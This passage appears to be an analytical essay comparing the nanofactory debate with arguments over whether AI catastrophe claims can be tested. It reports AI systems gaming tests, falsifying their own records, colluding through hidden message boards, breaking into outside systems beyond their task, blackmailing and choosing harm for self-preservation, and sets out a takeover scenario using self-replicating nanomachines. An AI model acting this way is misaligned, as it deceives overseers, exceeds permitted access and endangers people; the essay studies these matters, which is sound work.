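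That guess turned out well. In May 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported that it had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government paid for the work, and Freitas and Merkle are among the many coauthors. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, turned the usual microscope around. Instead of one sharp tip, they used tall molecules standing on a silicon surface as tools, with a flat silicon chip above them as the workpiece. Each tool is a small carbon cage containing a germanium atom, which holds a pair of carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. The experiment runs at 4 kelvin, about −269 degrees Celsius, and placing one pair takes four steps:

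1. The experimenters remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive sites where the carbon should go.
2. They raise the voltage to knock the iodine off a tool, exposing the carbon pair.
3. They turn the voltage to zero and bring chip and tool together and apart, going 50 trillionths of a meter closer each time, until an image shows that the tool has changed.
4. During the last retreat the bond to germanium breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the chip and settles across the two sites. They check it with a fresh tool.

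The team put the first pair in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent, and a second pair beside it in 71 of 73. They then added another pair on top of an existing one to make a chain of four carbon atoms, which worked in 45 of 49 attempts, and lengthened the neighboring pair the same way in 27 of 32. They also arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X. They identified the products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones and ruling out alternatives, so the evidence for the exact structures is good but indirect.

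Smalley argued in 2003 that two molecules pushed together will react mostly in unwanted ways. He was partly right, since the company's researchers did get a broad mixture of products on bare silicon. When they covered the silicon with hydrogen and opened only the two sites they wanted, the unwanted reactions nearly disappeared. Drexler had said that a designer who got the wrong product could change the arrangement, and here that worked. The list of dependable reactions is still short, but it now includes adding carbon to silicon and to carbon.

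The result also bears on how far to trust calculations. For the tool to work, the carbon-germanium bond must break before the carbon-silicon bond. A calculation on similar small molecules found the carbon-germanium bond slightly stronger, at 5.200 electron volts against 5.139, but in the experiment it broke as needed nearly every time. A simulation of the whole motion does show the transfer, but anyone who had relied on the bond strengths would have been too pessimistic, whereas the 2006 committee had worried that theorists' predictions would be too optimistic.

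A nanofactory is still a very long way off. If each outcome is independent, all four operations succeed in a row about 70 percent of the time, producing a pattern of eight carbon atoms. Without error correction, a sequence of a hundred steps at 93 percent each would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Drexler's calculations had reactions running at megahertz frequencies, whereas these experimenters stop to take an image after each small approach. The structures are short chains on a surface, not diamond or working machine parts.

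Even so, it is the kind of intermediate result that the 2006 committee asked for, and it should raise the estimate somewhat. Suppose such a result by 2026 was twice as likely if nanofactories are feasible as if they aren't. Then someone whose estimate had dropped from 60 to 43 percent because of the long absence of demonstrations should go back up to 60. The factor of two is invented, and a much larger one would be hard to defend, because reliable placement of carbon is possible even if some later step always fails.

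### Machines made of protein and DNA

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2010 that every living cell already contains molecular machines. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's main energy carrier, has a part that rotates freely. He called the ribosome a general assembler and predicted that critics would find some condition to exclude it. They did, but their conditions were reasonable, because a ribosome builds only proteins and works in water, while the dispute with Smalley was about stiff machines that do other chemistry without water.

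Researchers have made more progress with soft machines. They can fold DNA into spheres, cubes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to attack tumors in mice. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule, swings it across and puts it down, though changes in acidity drive the arm and no outside device positions the parts. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to designers of molecular machines. This progress supports the self-assembly stage that Drexler proposed to start with, but gives much less support to the later stages.

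One of Yudkowsky's readers suspected that nothing much better than cells is possible, because natural selection has had over a billion years to find it. Another reader answered with a list that included steel, wheels, transistors and lasers, none of which evolved. That is a good answer to the general claim, but it leaves open whether stiffness is the advantage that Drexler's supporters think it is.

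In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that diamond-like machines would far outclass biology because "static cling" holds cells together. Critics thought this misleading, because the long chains inside proteins have strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, as diamond does. The weaker forces mostly keep the chains folded. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a post, added that there are several kinds of strength, and that a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of protein. On the other side, the commenter Muireall explained under titotal's article that stiffness matters because it lets a machine work with atomic precision every time. A floppier machine has to tolerate chance and repair its errors, so it ends up much like biology.

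### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a larger role in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In his example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins. The proteins form a crude nanofactory, which builds better machines. Those machines build "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements in the air. The bacteria spread around the world, hide in human bloodstreams and kill everyone at once.

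Yudkowsky called this a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do. In 2007 he had called diamondoid nanosystems a best guess that was "merely rational". By 2022 he wrote that detailed analysis had found what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds". No demonstration between 2007 and 2022 explains the stronger wording. The carbon experiments in Ottawa came four years later and fall far short of building such nanosystems.

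titotal's article was a response to this scenario. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" had no matches in Google Scholar and seemed to go back to a tweet of Yudkowsky's from 2021, so a reader who looked it up might conclude that he was making things up. The idea was older than the phrase. Another reader traced airborne replicators powered by sunlight to an earlier paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. After reviewing the diamond research, titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 more years at the current pace, if it ever arrived. Moriarty agreed that the scenario was a very long way off, and noted that nobody had yet used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

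Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that what mattered was whether a million superintelligent AIs could do it within a few years, not the current pace. He put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at perhaps 80 percent, while titotal put it between 0 and 10 percent. But both thought there was about a 95 percent chance that some self-replicating machine more impressive than today's life is possible if it can be made of any material. Kokotajlo thought it only about 5 percent likely that a powerful nanofactory would turn out to be diamondoid.

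titotal and Kokotajlo still disagreed about speed. titotal expected laboratory work to be the bottleneck, since an AI would have to wait for human technicians or build an automated laboratory, which would probably take years. Kokotajlo thought that people following an AI's instructions could work faster than usual, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year. Neither had much evidence, and both said they were guessing. Moriarty's ten months with diamond support titotal's view, because a damaged tip and a difficult surface delayed his team, and better theory would not have solved either problem, although an AI might have moved to silicon sooner.

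Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion in November 2023 that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. titotal thought the new phrase was worse, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

Readers on LessWrong also argued about how much the criticism should matter to someone who accepted Yudkowsky's larger warning. One compared him to a passenger who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and who says it will hit a sandbar instead when an expert shows that the boilers are fine. The passenger may still be right, but listeners should become a little less confident. Another reader answered that the original warning was about a saboteur, and that the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do. The first reader's point still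 holds, because people usually pick their most convincing example. A serious problem with that example should lower confidence in the general claim, though perhaps not by much if the saboteur has many other ways to sink the ship.

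## The dispute over whether AI risk arguments can be tested, 2024 to 2026

Yudkowsky noted in 2007 that people who rejected nanofactories because nobody had seen one could reject artificial intelligence for the same reason. By 2024 hundreds of millions of people had used AI, but nobody had seen a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly everything. Yudkowsky was warning that one would kill everyone. He now expected critics to object that AI models had behaved well so far, so only a theorist would expect later ones to behave differently.

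### A fund that always pays

He answered this complaint in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a 2024 dialogue about a crooked investment fund. The fund's spokesman points out that past investors got back 144 percent of their money after two years. He calls it purely empirical to predict the same for the next investors, and dismisses any doubt as theory. A character called the Epistemologist replies that predicting future payments from past ones requires some theory that links them. The past payments fit both an honest fund that earns 20 percent a year and a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. Nobody has directly observed whether the manager is honest, so people have to choose between the two explanations on other grounds, such as how hard it is to earn 20 percent every year.

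The spokesman then calls the Epistemologist's view unfalsifiable because the Epistemologist won't say whether the fund will collapse within two years. The reply uses a coin as an analogy. The next toss has a good chance of disproving the claim that a coin always lands heads, while either result is consistent with the claim that the coin is fair. That is no reason to assume that a coin found in the street always lands heads.

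A scientist in the dialogue suggests extrapolating only within the "obvious" context of the past observations. The Epistemologist answers that the period before a swindler runs off with the money is also a context. The Epistemologist accepts simple extrapolation for the mass of the electron, which has no known parts and has come out the same in every measurement for a century, whereas a fund has many parts and people know a lot about how funds work.

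Near the end, another character applies all this to AI in five stages, and admits that they are vastly oversimplified:

1. Models comply, and are too simple to consider whether to wipe out humanity.
2. Models talk about it and make silly plans, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did under the name Sydney. Companies train them to stop talking that way.
3. Models have more coherent goals, but training can still get rid of the goals they reveal.
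4. Models hide their goals and show their trainers what the trainers want to see.
5. Models calculate that they would win, and kill everyone.

A model that looks friendly could be at stage one or stage four, since it would look friendly at both. The dialogue makes a good case that extrapolating from past behavior requires a theory, but a much weaker case that the five stages are likely. The fund seems suspicious because investigators have exposed many Ponzi schemes and know how they end, whereas nobody has watched an AI go from stage four to stage five.

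A reviewer who commented under the dialogue had looked for people who made the spokesman's argument in 2024 and found none. When the reviewer asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 for examples, its first concrete suggestion was the computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2015 remark that fearing killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Ng's comparison allowed that killer robots might exist someday. Readers had made the same straw man complaint in 2007. Another commenter said they often saw the argument, from anyone who uses the phrase "hypothetical risk" to end a conversation, and offered a recent essay as an example. The reviewer rightly rejected it because the essay does engage with theory.

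### Predictions about earlier systems

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book's central claim is that training methods like today's will give AIs preferences very different from human ones, and that once such AIs are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

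The three critics, who founded the AI company Mechanize, wrote that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They wanted a theory that is supported by evidence and makes predictions about earlier systems. They argued that a theory only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable".

One reader commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay with a link to the page on logical rudeness, Yudkowsky's term for ignoring the evidence someone has offered and demanding another kind. The charge doesn't fit, because Barnett and colleagues go through the book's evidence and would accept many kinds of observation. Another reader made a better objection, that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, so the case for expecting it has to rest on logical argument. But such an argument needs premises,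 and premises about what training does to a network should have consequences for networks that companies have already trained.

Yudkowsky and Soares did offer observations. Barnett and colleagues quote six from the book's online appendix:

1. Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left itself messages.
2. Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
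3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
4. Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that an "alien drives" theory predicts exactly this behavior. Barnett and colleagues replied that every example is distinctly human, since people also cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They added that such behavior is rare in both chatbots and people.

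The commenter S.K. responded to the essay point by point on LessWrong. Grok's developers had reportedly told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and S.K. argued that almost no human would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. also mentioned GPT-4o, which kept bringing up spirals and got users to post about them. The reviewer of the 2024 dialogue argued that an alien that wanted to persuade or threaten humans would do it in human language. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum considered the question irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

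Companies train these models on an enormous amount of human writing, so their misbehavior should look human whatever causes it. The six observations are therefore weak evidence for either alien or human drives. They are much better evidence against the view, which Yudkowsky and Soares attributed to the AI companies, that it is easy to make AIs nice. That is a reason to worry, but it falls far short of establishing the claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

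### What it costs to fit every outcome

The coin helps show what is right in the complaint about falsifiability. Five heads in a row are certain if the coin always lands heads, and have a probability of (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 1/32, if it is fair. The likelihood ratio is therefore 32 to 1 in favor of "always heads". If one coin in a thousand has two heads, the odds that this is one of them rise from 1 to 999 to 32 to 999, a probability of about 3 percent. After ten heads the odds are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. Yudkowsky is right that a claim isn't probable just because it is easy to refute. But a theory that fits every outcome becomes less probable relative to a bolder theory each time the bolder one predicts the outcome correctly.

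Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of having such a theory. They write that the two anticipated neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then said their views had been compatible with the new evidence all along. If so, the new evidence can't have made those views more likely to be true.

The book's authors reply that a model's friendly talk is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers kept training it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning would cast suspicion on anyone who acts kindly. A coworker who brings homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, they write, but nobody should believe so without specific evidence. The comparison is poor because people have long experience of coworkers, and nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies by repeatedly adjusting their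 brain.

Still, if Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehavior as evidence for their view, they have to count good behavior as evidence against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident if alien drives are common, and a 2 percent chance if it is easy to make AIs nice. One incident then favors alien drives by 10 to 1, while a model without an incident favors the view that niceness is easy by only 98 to 80. So it is fair to give a blackmail attempt far more weight than one clean record. But ten independent clean records in a row would favor that view by about 7.6 to 1.

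Some kinds of good behavior are even weaker evidence. Barnett and colleagues note that people rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answered that no known model could take over or survive without humans, so a model would gain nothing by trying. The lack of such cases is like the lack of a film of evolution, which is uninformative if nobody has a time camera.

Yudkowsky has also long argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a strong chess program will beat a human, though the human can't foresee its moves. People are confident about this because they have seen the program's earlier games, but a forecast about superintelligence needs some other support.

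### Is there a physics of AI goals?

Drexler's claims were supported by the standard physics behind his simulated gears. The closest equivalent in the argument about AI is the first premise of *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025; also signed by Yudkowsky and Soares), that AI progress won't stop at the human level. *The Problem* cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Brains are physical objects, and no known law prevents other physical objects from outperforming them. This premise seems about as secure as the claim that powered flight was possible in 1900.

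The other premises are that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong, and that this would be lethal. For the second of these, the obvious place to look for a law is training itself, which follows an exact rule called gradient descent:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η∇L(θ<sub>old</sub>)

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, L measures its error on the training examples, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A computer applies this rule many times, and each step usually makes the error a little smaller. Nobody in the dispute doubts the rule, but it only gives the next set of numbers. Many different goals could produce the same behavior on the training examples, and we cannot tell from the rule which of them a network has acquired or what it will do in a new situation.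 Drexler's argument had a similar gap between describing a single gear and predicting how a whole factory would work.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but nobody could have predicted beforehand that those people would like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that selection acts only on the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they expect a much closer fit between training and result. They compare training to upbringing instead, because someone raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too.

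The difference they point out between evolution and gradient descent is real, and it weakens the book's argument. But upbringing is also only an analogy. S.K. pointed out that it works badly for extramarital sex, which people still have in societies that condemn it. Neither side can calculate how likely a given training process is to produce a given goal, the way Drexler could calculate a reaction rate. In that respect, the case for AI catastrophe has a weaker foundation than the case for the nanofactory had. Its one advantage is that researchers can study thousands of working AIs, whereas Moriarty's team struggled for ten months to get a clear image of diamond.

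How much those AIs reveal depends on whether people can learn from small failures before a large one. According to the book, engineers must solve the problem while AI is too weak to win, and the solution must then work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no such sharp line and expect AIs that can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. In their view, developers would notice and fix problems in such systems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

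### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Two of the investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was a METR contractor.

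Through an oversight, many of the agents had impossible exercises. Looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They held back from simply submitting the codes because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them, although OpenAI was running no such check.

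So the agents tried to deceive a scorer that did not exist. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones. Others learned to falsify their own records, and about 7 percent of the records contain small tests of this. Agents with little left to gain ran experiments that could ruin their own runs, to help the other agents. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined even though they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task.

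This is strong evidence against the idea that a model that usually behaves well has adopted its developers' intentions. It fits the explanation that training taught the agents to aim for a passing score. That would partly vindicate Barnett and colleagues' slogan "You do get what you train for", though developers can train for a score when they want something else. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so this explanation remains a guess.

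The attack does little to settle whether the drives are alien, because human students also cheat and help their friends cheat. It also fits the 2025 essay's forecast that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, since the essay gave "reward hacking", or gaming the measure of success, as an example.

The evidence on hidden plots is more favorable to the critics. Whenever the investigators saw agents reasoning about falsifying records, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also wrote out their schemes in reasoning that an investigator could read. A model at Yudkowsky's fourth stage would have been more careful. This counts against the view that these models were already hiding a long-term plan, but it is little evidence about their successors.

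Barnett and colleagues' point about rarity looks weaker. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined. These agents were not a random sample, since most had come to the board looking for a way to cheat. Even so, the behavior seems to have been rare mainly because few agents had the chance to take part.

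The evidence is mixed for Barnett and colleagues' argument about fixing problems over time. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. People discovered, survived and studied the attack, as Barnett and colleagues expect to happen before superintelligence. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might also be the last.

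### Clean records

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a better idea of how often such incidents occur. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe. A rate of four in 481 million may understate the risk, because in many of those records the model probably had no chance to do anything similar. In an earlier search, Anthropic had found three of the incidents among about 141,000 records in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000.

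In all four tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. It is therefore hard to tell from these incidents whether the model was willing to attack real companies or believed it was playing a game.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument similar to the spokesman's but far more careful. One reason Anthropic gives for thinking that its models have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that testers have missed, is its experience with earlier models. It also gives other reasons, including experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, and warns that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

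METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, rather than that training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but the reviewers say Anthropic removed nothing and their conclusions did not change.

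If the risk is low because models have limited ability, their clean record is a poor guide to more capable models. That supports the Epistemologist's warning about contexts, but it doesn't make it likely that later models will be hostile. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, had already combined the two views in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

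A better test would use models that could do serious harm and believe that nobody is watching. Yudkowsky and Soares should lose confidence if such models became more trustworthy as they became more capable, without training aimed at each particular fault, and Barnett and colleagues should lose confidence if the models behaved well only when they thought someone was watching. Giving a dangerous model a real opportunity to do harm is reckless, so researchers have to stage a false one, and the result is weak evidence if the model recognizes the test. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.
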